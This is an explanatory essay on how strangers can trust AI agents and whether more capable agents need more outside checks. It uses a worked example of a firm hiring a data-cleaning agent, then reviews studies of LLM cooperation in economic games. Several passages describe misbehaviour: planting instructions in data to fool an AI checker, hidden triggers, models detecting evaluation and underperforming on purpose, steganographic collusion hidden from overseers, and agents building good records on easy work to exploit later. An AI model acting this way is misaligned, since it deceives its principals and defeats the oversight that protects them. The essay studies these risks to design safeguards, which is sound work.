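# Trust between strangers and AI agents: whether stronger agents need more or less outside infrastructure

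## What a stranger needs to know before relying on an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying, negotiating or writing code, with limited human supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model, so the agent can plan its next step. An agent acts for a principal, who is a person or organisation, and deals with counterparties, which may be people, firms or other agents. A counterparty is a stranger if it shares no history, employer or existing agreement with the principal. The problem of trust between strangers and agents is how either side can find good reasons to rely on the other, and what protects it if doing so turns out to be a mistake.

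At the end of 2026, agents are an ordinary consumer product. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) says each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the user has left, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Many of the errands are small. A business founder in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* uses an agent to return online purchases and had it book an appointment with an electric company.

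Companies have been cautious in deploying agents. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups on behalf of the Australian government. They found companies using internal agents whose output staff or software can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow duties and strict guardrails. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare, so a firm whose agent hires another firm's agent would be somewhat ahead of common practice.

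### A firm hires an unknown agent

Suppose a small firm that sells garden furniture has 20,000 customer records, many of them duplicates or out of date. The firm's AI agent has to clean them up before a mailing, and it finds another agent in an online listing that offers to do the work for $200. Neither the firm nor its agent has dealt with this cleaning agent before, and the cleaning agent can't start without the customers' names, addresses and order histories.

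The firm can see the cleaning agent's listing and price, but not who runs it. The operator might be a data company, a hobbyist or a thief who collects customer lists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the web's certificate system authenticates domains, not conduct, so a valid security certificate on the website would help little. The firm also cannot see which model the agent runs on or what instructions the operator has written, and the operator could change either between jobs. It does not know whether the agent is competent enough to avoid merging two different customers called J. Martin, or whether it will keep a copy of the data. It also does not know who will pay if something goes wrong, and the damage from a leaked customer list could be many times the $200 fee.

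Much the same gaps appear in proposals for agent systems. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sets four requirements for agents that deal across organisations:

- an identifier that another organisation can verify without prior contact
- trust that crosses organisational boundaries without a common authority above them
- a way to check which model and prompt are actually running
- a way to trace every action afterwards to the identity and the model that produced it

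*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, among other things. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, considers the movement of personal data between services and asks who is behind the software, whether the user has properly authorised it, and what it will do with the data, including its privacy policy and security methods. A firm with all these answers would know whom to pursue after a loss, but not whether that party could pay.

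The possible failures also differ in how far the firm can repair them. If the cleaning agent garbles the records, the firm can restore a backup, but it has no comparable remedy if the agent sends copies outside the firm. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot reverse such a transfer by itself and has to rely on cooperation, contract or law, all of which work at human speed.

The cleaning agent's operator also doesn't know whether the firm will pay for finished work, or whether the records contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. The exchange is a social dilemma because each party gains by not cooperating (the firm by withholding the fee, the operator by skimping on the work or selling the list), although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

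### Trust, trustworthiness and intent

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes trust as a decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given context, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify that reliance. The furniture firm could trust an untrustworthy agent, for example by handing its list to a thief with a polished listing. It could also turn away an honest and skilful agent because it has no way of checking it, in which case the database stays dirty and a sale is lost.

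Trust is also specific to a task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats it as a context-dependent judgement about whether relying on another actor is warranted. The firm might sensibly let the cleaning agent work on its public product catalogue but keep it away from the customer list.

According to Hu and Rong (2025) in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, trusting another party requires believing that it is both competent and willing to do the task. They separate trust from mere reliance on regular behaviour. A person can rely on a sorting program without considering its motives, but trusting an agent involves assuming something about its motives or integrity. For an AI agent, intent can be shorthand for what the agent is disposed to do under the conditions it will actually meet. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish between capability, which is whether an agent can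 perform an action, and propensity, which is whether it will.

Competence and intent call for different evidence. The firm could test the cleaning agent's competence by sending it 200 invented records with known duplicates and counting how many it finds. This wouldn't show whether the agent keeps copies, because an agent that copies everything would clean the sample just as well. Reid and colleagues note that one example is enough to show that an agent has a capability, but showing that it lacks one would take exhaustive testing against a party that may be trying to hide it. The firm also has to consider the operator's intent, since the operator can sell the list even if the model would refuse to.

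### Infrastructure outside the agent

One response is to improve the agent by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this a system-level intervention and argue that it will not be enough when agents from many sources interact. They propose to complement it with agent infrastructure, meaning protocols and technical systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. They compare this to road safety, where driver training acts on the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras act on the situations drivers meet.

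One of the three functions Chan and colleagues give this infrastructure is attribution, which ties actions, properties and other information to particular agents, their users or other actors. Attribution includes identity binding, which authenticates a person or organisation and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. A system could keep the identity private and reveal it only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. Attribution also includes certification, in which someone makes, verifies and if necessary revokes claims about an agent, such as what data it collects or which tools it can use. These claims may have to attach to an instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory, because two copies of the same model can behave differently.

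Their second function is to shape interactions. A service might give agents a separate channel, an oversight layer might let a person step in before an action goes through, and a commitment device might enforce an agreement between two agents. The third is to detect and remedy harm through incident reports and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. For the furniture firm, attribution could supply the operator's name and an auditor's statement about data retention. An oversight layer could hold the transfer until someone at the firm approves it, and a rollback could restore garbled records.

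Chan and colleagues note that an agent's ID is useful only if others recognise it, while oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctions even if few others adopt them. The furniture firm could install an approval step tomorrow, but an identity system would be of little use to it if the cleaning agent's operator had no reason to join.

Trust infrastructure is a related term with a slightly different scope. It covers the systems, protocols and institutions outside the agent that give others reason to rely on it or protect them if it fails. This includes insurers, auditors and courts, but not a message format that only lets two agents communicate. Riley uses the phrase for dull and transparent institutions that "test and validate trust on behalf of people", so that ordinary users don't have to think about it.

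### Three settings

How much of this infrastructure a stranger can count on depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent in the system. Trust rests on provenance, meaning that the organisation knows where each agent came from and what it has permission to do. If the cleaning agent belonged to the furniture firm, the firm could read its instructions, keep its logs and switch it off. Mistakes could still spread from one agent to the next, but it would be clear who runs each agent.

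Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. Trust is then mediated. The furniture firm still could not look inside the cleaning agent, whose operator has its own interests, but it could rely on the marketplace's identity checks, terms of participation and dispute process. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because an international framework connects the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems.

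An open environment has no central authority that can issue identities to everyone or expel anyone, and trust is either verified or absent. The furniture firm is in this setting unless the listing where it found the data-cleaning agent comes with enforceable rules. An operator can mount a Sybil attack, which means creating many false identities to distort a system that counts identities, or practise whitewashing, which means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The firm can then only judge an agent by its behaviour, which Reid and colleagues regard as weak evidence because it accumulates only over repeated dealings and an adversary can manipulate it. If the cleaned database comes back with a column missing, the firm cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or did it deliberately.

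Most of the technical standards for identifying AI agents already exist, but Reid and colleagues find that there is no widely trusted body to issue and verify agents' identities. Such a body would be comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free service that made encrypted web connections nearly universal. They advise organisations to assume, until one exists, that any counterparty may be adversarial. An organisation can then restrict its own agent to a narrow set of harmless actions, or join voluntary standards that let participating agents verify one another.

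An organisation's deployment choices, rather than its technical ability, determine which setting it is in, and it can change settings without noticing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a service agent for human customers. Once a customer sends their own agent, the company is dealing with a system it only partly governs.

### Direct verification, reputation and external checks

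A stranger can rely on an agent in three broad ways. Direct verification means checking for oneself that an agent, or its work, is as claimed. A reputation system is a shared record of past conduct that future counterparties consult. An external check is a safeguard provided by a third party or by rules, such as identity binding, certification, escrow, insurance or liability.

Hu and Rong use a finer division of six trust models, drawn from the protocols that technology companies and blockchain developers have proposed for agents. A brief is a credential that vouches for an agent, and a claim is a statement in the agent's own profile. Proof is cryptographic or hardware-based evidence. It includes attestations, which are signed statements, often produced by hardware, about what software is running or what was computed. Stake is money that an agent or its operator deposits and loses if misconduct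 is established. Reputation has its ordinary meaning, and constraint is a technical limit on what the agent can do. The table applies the six models to the furniture firm.

| Model | What the firm could rely on | Main weakness | Broad way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | An auditor's signed credential about the operator and its data handling | May outlast the good conduct it certified | External check |
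| Claim | The cleaning agent's own listing | Nobody has verified it | None, until something else tests it |
| Proof | An attestation of the software that processed the records | Shows what ran, not whether running it was harmless | Direct verification |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator loses if it leaks the list | Someone has to detect and establish the leak | External check |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Newcomers have none, and false identities can inflate them | Reputation |
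| Constraint | A sealed workspace that blocks copying | Restricts useful work, and the seal may fail | External check |

The match is inexact in places. The firm can check an attestation's signature itself, but it still has to trust the hardware's maker. Constraint may come from a platform's rules or from the firm's own precautions, and Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it, since people need to assume less about an agent's intentions when it can do less.

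Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough, and they recommend stronger evidence as the possible harm rises. For their lowest tier, which covers tasks such as public queries and drafts, they accept claims and available credentials. For the highest, which covers life-critical work, they would combine every mechanism and add human control. They compared designs and their likely points of attack but ran no experiments, so the scheme is an untested proposal. Sorting tasks into tiers also takes some care. Although the firm can reverse every change to the records, the database job is less safe than it looks, because the agent has to read private data first and the firm cannot undo that.

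### Five aspects of capability

To call one agent more capable than another can mean several things, and they need not change together.

Reliability is the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. Reid and colleagues contrast it with capability, which people often measure as success under given conditions. An agent that once cleaned a database perfectly has shown that it can do the job, but the firm would rather know how often it fails.

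The range of tasks that principals delegate to an agent reflects permission as well as skill. Each added task gives the agent more ways to make mistakes, even if the underlying model doesn't change. For example, the furniture firm might let the same cleaning agent email customers about their addresses, and later let it issue refunds.

Strategic skill is the ability to work out what a counterparty knows and wants, and to use that to bargain, cooperate or deceive. A cleaning agent with this skill might guess that the firm has a mailing deadline and raise its price. The skill can also make new kinds of agreement possible. Chan and colleagues expect commitment devices to be most useful when agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

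In the database example, skill at checking others would let the firm's agent notice that the two J. Martins have been merged into one, or that a credential belongs to a different operator. Skill at attack covers finding flaws in software, faking identities, planting instructions in data and breaking out of a restricted workspace. The firm wants its own agent to be good at checking and has to worry that the cleaning agent is good at attack, so the gap between the two agents can matter as much as how skilled either one is.

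## Arguments that capability raises or lowers the need for outside checks

An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less protection on any given job, but people tend to give better agents bigger jobs, which need more protection. A simple decision rule makes it possible to compare these two effects.

### A decision rule

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to give a job to an agent it does not know. Let G be the gain if the job goes well, q the probability of a harmful failure, and L the loss that such a failure causes. The firm can buy safeguards, such as insurance or escrow (a third party holds the payment until the firm accepts the work). These prevent or repay a share r of the loss, and they cost c. Relying on the agent pays on average if

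(1 − q)G − q(1 − r)L > c

The left side is the chance of success times the gain, minus the chance of failure times the part of the loss that the firm still bears after the safeguards.

Without safeguards, the firm expects to lose qL. Safeguards reduce this expected loss by qrL, so they are worth buying only if they cost less than qrL. Even a perfect safeguard (r = 1) saves only qL, so a firm that cares only about average results would pay no more than that. A firm that one large loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay more, as people do when they insure a house.

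The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | q | L | Most that protection is worth (qL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent on a small job | 5% | £100 | £5 |
| Stronger agent on the same job | 1% | £100 | £1 |
| Stronger agent with access worth £500,000 | 1% | £500,000 | £5,000 |

The stronger agent fails a fifth as often, so protection on the small job is worth a fifth as much. That saving disappears once the firm risks more than £500.

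Safeguards can also determine whether a job goes ahead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the job with £500,000 at stake would bring in £3,000. Without protection the firm expects to gain £2,970 and lose £5,000, so it should refuse. A safeguard that costs £500 and covers 80% of the loss cuts the expected loss to £1,000, and the firm can expect to come out £1,470 ahead.

So far q has been the same whatever the stakes. That is reasonable for accidents, but a strategic agent may fail exactly when L is large. Imagine an agent that does 1,000 jobs, of which 999 put £100 at risk and one puts £500,000 at risk, and that steals only on the large one. Its failure rate is 0.1% and the average stake is about £600, so multiplying the two suggests an expected loss of 60p per job. The real average loss is £500 per job. In statistical terms,

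E[qL] = E[q]E[L] + Cov(q, L)

where E is the average over jobs and Cov(q, L) measures how far failures and high stakes go together. The covariance is near zero for accidents that have nothing to do with the stakes. It could be negative for an agent that takes more care over important work, and for the thief it accounts for almost the whole loss.

Capability can change every term in the rule. People who think it reduces the need for outside checks mostly expect q and c to fall. People who think it increases the need point to a larger L, failures that cluster where the stakes are high, and a lower r, because a skilled agent may be able to defeat the safeguard.

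### Fewer errors and cheaper bargaining

The simplest argument for needing fewer outside checks is that better agents fail less often at the same task. A second is that a firm's own agent can do the investigating and haggling that the firm would otherwise skip or leave to a broker.

Transaction costs are the effort of finding a counterparty, negotiating terms, writing a contract and monitoring compliance. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs are central to how organisations are shaped, since a firm may do a task itself when contracting for it is too much trouble. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI agents could do these kinds of task at very low marginal cost. An agent can read every review instead of a few, and compare sources until it finds a discrepancy. For a user buying a first house, it can draw on the experience of millions of transactions.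 The furniture firm's agent could do much the same before hiring the data-cleaning agent, which would lower c.

Krier takes the idea further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, where he imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. In one example, a delivery truck's agent finds that driving down a certain street costs extra because a child there has asthma. It either pays the residents' agents a clean-air fee or takes another route. Nobody would draft a contract over such a small fee today, but Krier suggests that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies in computing.

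Krier's agents replace much of what planners and lawyers do, but they still depend on a good deal of outside infrastructure to enforce the results. Where enforcing a contract would cost more than the contract is worth, he relies on automated escrow and reputation systems. If the truck's owner agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, he wants a court to be able to compel payment. He also wants the state to deal with people who aren't bargaining at all, such as someone who intends to release a pathogen.

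Shahidi and colleagues conclude that markets will need new forms of identity verification, because as agents get better at passing for people, one operator can run many false identities with less risk of detection. Agents also make applications and bids less informative by reducing the effort they take. A carefully tailored job application used to show that the applicant was serious, but employers now receive large numbers of them. The furniture firm might likewise get a thousand well-written bids for its database job and learn little from any of them. Platforms may respond by charging for each post or bid, which would be a new outside check resulting from the agents' efficiency. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

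### ARIA's plan for agents that arrange their own security

Agents might also reduce their dependence on others by designing their own protection. *Scaling Trust* (version 2, February 2026) is the plan for a research programme on this idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. It lists three things agents need to represent people well: alignment (acting on their users' preferences), intelligence (being able to do the task), and coordination (being able to negotiate with others and verify what they do, even when the parties have competing aims and one knows more than the other).

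ARIA leaves alignment and intelligence to industry and claims that coordination can be separated from them, so work can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for a counterparty such as the cleaning agent, whose motives matter much less if a protocol prevents it from seeing customers' names. It is less plausible for the user's own agent, which in ARIA's design has to turn the user's vague wishes into a precise security policy before any protocol can enforce them. A misaligned agent could write the wrong policy and then carry it out perfectly. ARIA itself asks how to avoid losing control through badly specified goals.

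The component that turns a policy into a working protocol is the security reasoner, which ARIA describes at four levels:

- Level 1, an assistant that finds information and makes suggestions while a person takes the security decisions
- Level 2, an orchestrator that plans the work and runs known protocols with approved tools, but does not design new ones
- Level 3, an engineer that designs and builds complex protocols on the fly
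- Level 4, a researcher that discovers new cryptographic methods and new classes of vulnerability

The November 2025 version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* placed the technology of the time at Level 1 and proposed focusing on Levels 2 and 4. The February version drops both statements, so the Level 1 placement is best read as a judgement from late 2025.

One of ARIA's examples resembles the furniture firm's problem. A borrower shares a financial history with a lender under a contract that limits what the lender may keep, and a cryptographic proof shows that the lender has deleted the rest. If such proofs worked for customer lists, the firm would have less reason to care who ran the cleaning agent.

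To find out whether agents can do this, ARIA planned an arena, open to anyone, with prize funds of several million pounds. In a typical challenge, several agents would each receive a task and security policies, then deal with one another live. Their scores would combine utility (how well they completed the task) and security (whether they kept to the policies). Both are needed because an agent that refused every deal would leak nothing but also fail at its task. Red teams would enter only to make other agents break their policies. In one proposed game, agents would earn points for finding which items appear in both their private data sets, and lose points if either side learned anything more.

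ARIA says it wants agents to make contracts "without intermediaries", but it also funds "scalable trust infrastructure". These aims are compatible if an intermediary means a platform that controls identity, rules and fees, and can see everything that passes through it. ARIA would replace the platform with shared protocols, cryptography and secure hardware, so the furniture firm would still depend on infrastructure it had not built. In the November version, ARIA expected the need for these technologies to grow as AI became more capable. ARIA is therefore betting that capability changes which infrastructure strangers need, which gives little support to the view that they will need none.

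The February plan also lists its authors' worries:

- Misaligned agents or malicious people could use cryptography to collude against humans.
- Making the physical world easier for agents to verify could make surveillance easier.
- Early versions could leak information if many people adopted them.
- People without access to the tools could fall further behind.

The concern about collusion is hard to separate from the programme's aims. ARIA thinks one advantage agents have over people and older software is steganographic communication, which hides the true nature of a message from anyone overseeing it.

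### Larger delegations and better deception

On the other side, the most direct argument concerns the size of the job. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that chooses a budget B for checking its agents. With some letters changed, the firm minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))A

Here C(B) is what checking costs, A is the amount of work the firm gives to agents, and s(B) is the share of that work it can verify. The term τ measures how well aligned the agents are, and ℓ measures the firm's liability for harm from unverified work. The best budget rises with A and ℓ and falls as τ improves. If liability stays constant, the firm should spend less on checking only if misalignment shrinks faster than deployment grows, much as qL falls only if failures decline faster than stakes rise.

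The liability term shows why a firm's own calculation can understate the need for checks. If the furniture firm's customers bear most of the harm from a leak, the firm's private L is small and it may sensibly decide not to check, even though the customers still need the protection. As ℓ approaches zero in the model, spending on checks falls to the minimum, however large the total damage. Catalini and colleagues want strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit rules to raise that spending.

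Better deception affects both q and r. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite controlled experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. The threats they list include attacks on the check itself. The cleaning agent could plant instructions in the finished database that cause an AI checker to approve it. It could also deliver clean records containing a hidden trigger for later use, which an ordinary quality test would miss.

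Alignment training is meant to prevent such behaviour. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan calls this training necessary but gives two reasons why it may not be enough. It may not carry over to situations that developers did not foresee, especially when agents work for long periods among many other parties, and competition may lead companies to release systems before they are safe. He therefore wants agent infrastructure as a backup. An agent trying to scam someone has to contact the victim and get money transferred, so the scam fails if everyone refuses to deal with the agent.

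Chan's main example is an agent ID. Websites could use their existing anti-bot software to block any agent without a valid ID, though he considers enforcement an open question. The argument holds even if alignment usually succeeds, because the backup is needed only when training fails. It doesn't show that the benefits of any particular ID system outweigh its drawbacks.

In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a conversation with Filan, Chan responds to that problem by favoring infrastructure that people can scale up or down with the evidence. If agents turn out to be mostly harmless, an ID could contain only an identifier, with nothing about the user. If they often evade their limits, the ID could name an accountable person and list the agent's tools, so that others could be wary of an agent with too many. A switch that let one authority shut down any agent would be harder to withdraw, and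 a government might misuse it.

Chan also gave Filan an example in which his GPT-6 agent deals with someone else's more capable GPT-7 agent (both were hypothetical at the time). To avoid being fooled, he would use an AI control protocol, in which weaker but trusted models monitor a stronger model that may not be trustworthy. His agent could download such a protocol but might not be able to invent one, so the weaker side would need outside help.

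How often one side's agent outmatches the other's depends partly on price. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. For people who still cannot afford one, he suggests publicly funded agents, similar to public defenders. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because an agent may perform better with more computing power, and prices could then rise with the stakes of the deal. They expect the benefit of adding computing power to diminish at some point. If it diminishes slowly, a large company's agent will usually outmatch a household's.

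### Checking less as trust grows

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a position between the two sides. They expect the delegator to update its trust in an agent as it monitors the agent's work. The delegator can do less monitoring and verification when it trusts the agent more, so checking falls with capability only where evidence has built up that the agent deserves that trust.

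They call the practical version graduated authority. An agent with little track record has a cap on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong track record works with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation score suddenly drops, the system cancels its permissions. The furniture firm might start the cleaning agent on 200 records and check every one, then check only a sample as the results came in.

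The need for outside checks also depends on the task. Software with a good set of tests is easy to check, so even an untrusted agent can write it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive human oversight. When a task is too hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues would keep splitting it until someone can check each part. For very small, predictable jobs they would skip the whole process, because negotiating and verifying could cost more than the job is worth. The invented example, with its £1 of useful protection, supports the same conclusion.

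They would keep some checks even for agents with a good record. Agents would have access to sensitive systems only as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. They also propose compulsory verification for some kinds of work, such as handling financial transactions and health data, partly because agents that compete on price would otherwise cut safety checks.

Graduated authority is a sensible way to handle accidental failures, since 200 clean records are some evidence about the next 200. It is much weaker against a strategic agent, because it assumes that conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes, and an agent can build a good record on easy work to exploit later. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Their compulsory checks on high-stakes work protect better against this because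 they apply however good the record is. The framework is a proposal, and they report no experiment with it.

### Whether checking gets cheaper as fast as doing

Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI lowers the cost of checking work, c, as quickly as it lowers the cost of doing the work. If it does, the firm's own agent could keep up with the agents the firm hires. Several papers from 2026 argue that it won't keep up.

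Catalini and colleagues give the most formal version. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

w × t / S

where w is the wage of a human expert, t is the time before the true result becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. More computing power does not appear in this formula at all, so the gap widens. It widens further if automation removes the junior jobs in which people gain experience.

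The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people do the verifying. If AI can verify well, the cost of checking should also fall as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check and so create false confidence. This objection is serious when the two use similar AI models, but the paper's theoretical model doesn't establish how often their errors coincide, which has to be measured.

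*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) explains that checking an AI-written analysis is hard for a person because the reader has to work out what the calculation should have been, follow each step, and decide whether any departure is an error or a harmless variation. Someone who does the analysis personally has already done most of that thinking. The extra work grows with the task's complexity. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that better generation lets one person produce many plausible papers, each of which someone has to check separately. It acknowledges that AI checkers will improve but predicts that the effort of generating papers and the effort of checking them will keep scaling differently.

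In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI models wrote misinformation articles and an AI agent fact-checked them. With Grok-4.1-Fast, an article cost 0.13 cents to write and an estimated 21.6 cents to check, a ratio of 169 to 1. Web searches made up 14.36 cents of the checking cost, so checking would have cost about 110 times as much as writing even if the checking model had been free.

This ratio shows the cost at one moment, not whether the gap is growing. Part of the gap exists because the estimate priced the checker at the rates of a more expensive model, Sonnet 4.6. More importantly, the decision rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents, so spending 22 cents to avoid an expected loss of £5 is worthwhile however little the work cost to produce. The ratio matters when strangers can send unlimited cheap material, as with the thousand bids for the database job, because the recipient then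 pays to check offers it never wanted.

Quality may also fall if people stop checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) presents a theory in which evaluators stop checking once a check costs more than its expected benefit. Buyers then pay the same for careful and careless work, careful producers leave the market, and average quality falls. Something similar could happen with reliable agents. As q falls, each check finds less and looks like a waste of money. But if the chance of a check helped keep operators honest, q may rise once the checks stop.

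### Where the two sides make different predictions

Researchers could test several of the claims that divide the two sides.

- Do total losses fall as agents improve? If capability lowers the need for protection, the average loss per job should shrink even as people hand over more money and data. The opposing view predicts fewer failures but larger total losses. The count has to include harm to third parties, such as the furniture firm's customers.
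- Do agents misbehave more when the stakes are higher? A tester could give an agent the same task with £100 and then £500,000 at risk. A flat failure rate would support graduated authority, although an agent that recognised the test might behave well in both.
- Can a weaker agent catch a stronger one? Krier's personal advocates need to hold their own against better-funded opponents, while Chan expects the weaker side to need a shared protocol. The useful measurement is how detection changes as the gap in skill widens.
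- Does the cost of checking to a fixed standard fall as fast as the cost of doing the work? The answer probably differs between software with good tests and open-ended research, so an average over all tasks would hide it.
- Can agents make safe agreements without a platform between them? Scores from ARIA's arena would bear on this if security held up against strong red teams without a large loss of utility.
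- Do more capable agents cooperate with strangers when nothing outside rewards them for it? If they do, q falls without any infrastructure. If they take advantage instead, each gain in capability makes outside incentives more important.

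## Experiments on how capable agents treat strangers

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents cooperate with strangers without outside rewards for doing so. Most tests are small games played for points. These games are artificial, but they let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the model, its instructions or the rules for enforcing a deal.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. A player therefore earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theorists call defection dominant. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.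 The furniture firm and the operator of the data-cleaning agent face a similar choice if neither expects to deal with the other again.

### Models that reason before answering

In 2025 two research groups reported that some models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Li and Shirado (*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, 2025) compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above multiplied by 100, and their prompt explained the rules but did not tell the model to maximise its points. This table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

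| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

The effect was far from uniform. DeepSeek's model hardly ever cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always cooperated with it.

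The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone. They used a public goods game, in which each of four players can put 100 points into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all four. Each point contributed returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning.

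When the game ran for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding (taking a share of the pot without contributing), and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less as well. A user who compared earnings only within a mixed group would therefore pick o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less.

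Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without such sanctions. The prompts again set no goal. Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional (non-reasoning) model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while none of the four conventional models ever gave that little.

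In the same study, more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The average contribution of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could do only one run at high effort, so the last figure is weak evidence.

Newer models cooperate even less in one-shot games, and whether they reason no longer makes much difference. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, and all except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, and again only GPT-4o cooperated in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that reasoning and non-reasoning models behave alike because developers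 now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

### What defection shows about an agent

CoopEval prompted every model to maximise its total points. In a one-shot game where defection is dominant, a model that follows this instruction should defect, and a principal who gave the instruction would see cooperation as a mistake. Defection in CoopEval is therefore competent play, and it is weak evidence of whether the model would cheat a customer. The options were neutrally labelled A0 and A1, and choosing A1 broke no promise, whereas an operator who sells the furniture firm's customer list would probably break both a contract and the law.

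The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because both 2025 studies found defection without it. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) compared agents told to maximise their own payoff, agents told to maximise the group's total, and agents given neither instruction. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player also chose how much effort to make, and no contract could depend on that effort. The table gives the average score for group welfare, out of 100.

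| Agreement between the agents | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Discussed and agreed, but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by software | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Without instructions or an agreement, four of the five models scored 2 or less, so by default they treated a stranger much as a selfish player would. An unenforced agreement raised the average to 88.7. The models may have kept their word, or the discussion may have helped them find the better outcome, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The same agreement did little to raise the scores of agents instructed to be selfish.

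A counterparty therefore needs to know more than which model an agent runs on. The cleaning agent could run on a model that usually honours agreements and still be a bad partner because of one line in a prompt that the furniture firm never sees. The right remedy also depends on whether an agent has a bad character or is competently selfish. A competent selfish agent should respond to incentives, so a designer can try to change the rules it operates under instead of changing the agent.

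### The four mechanisms in CoopEval

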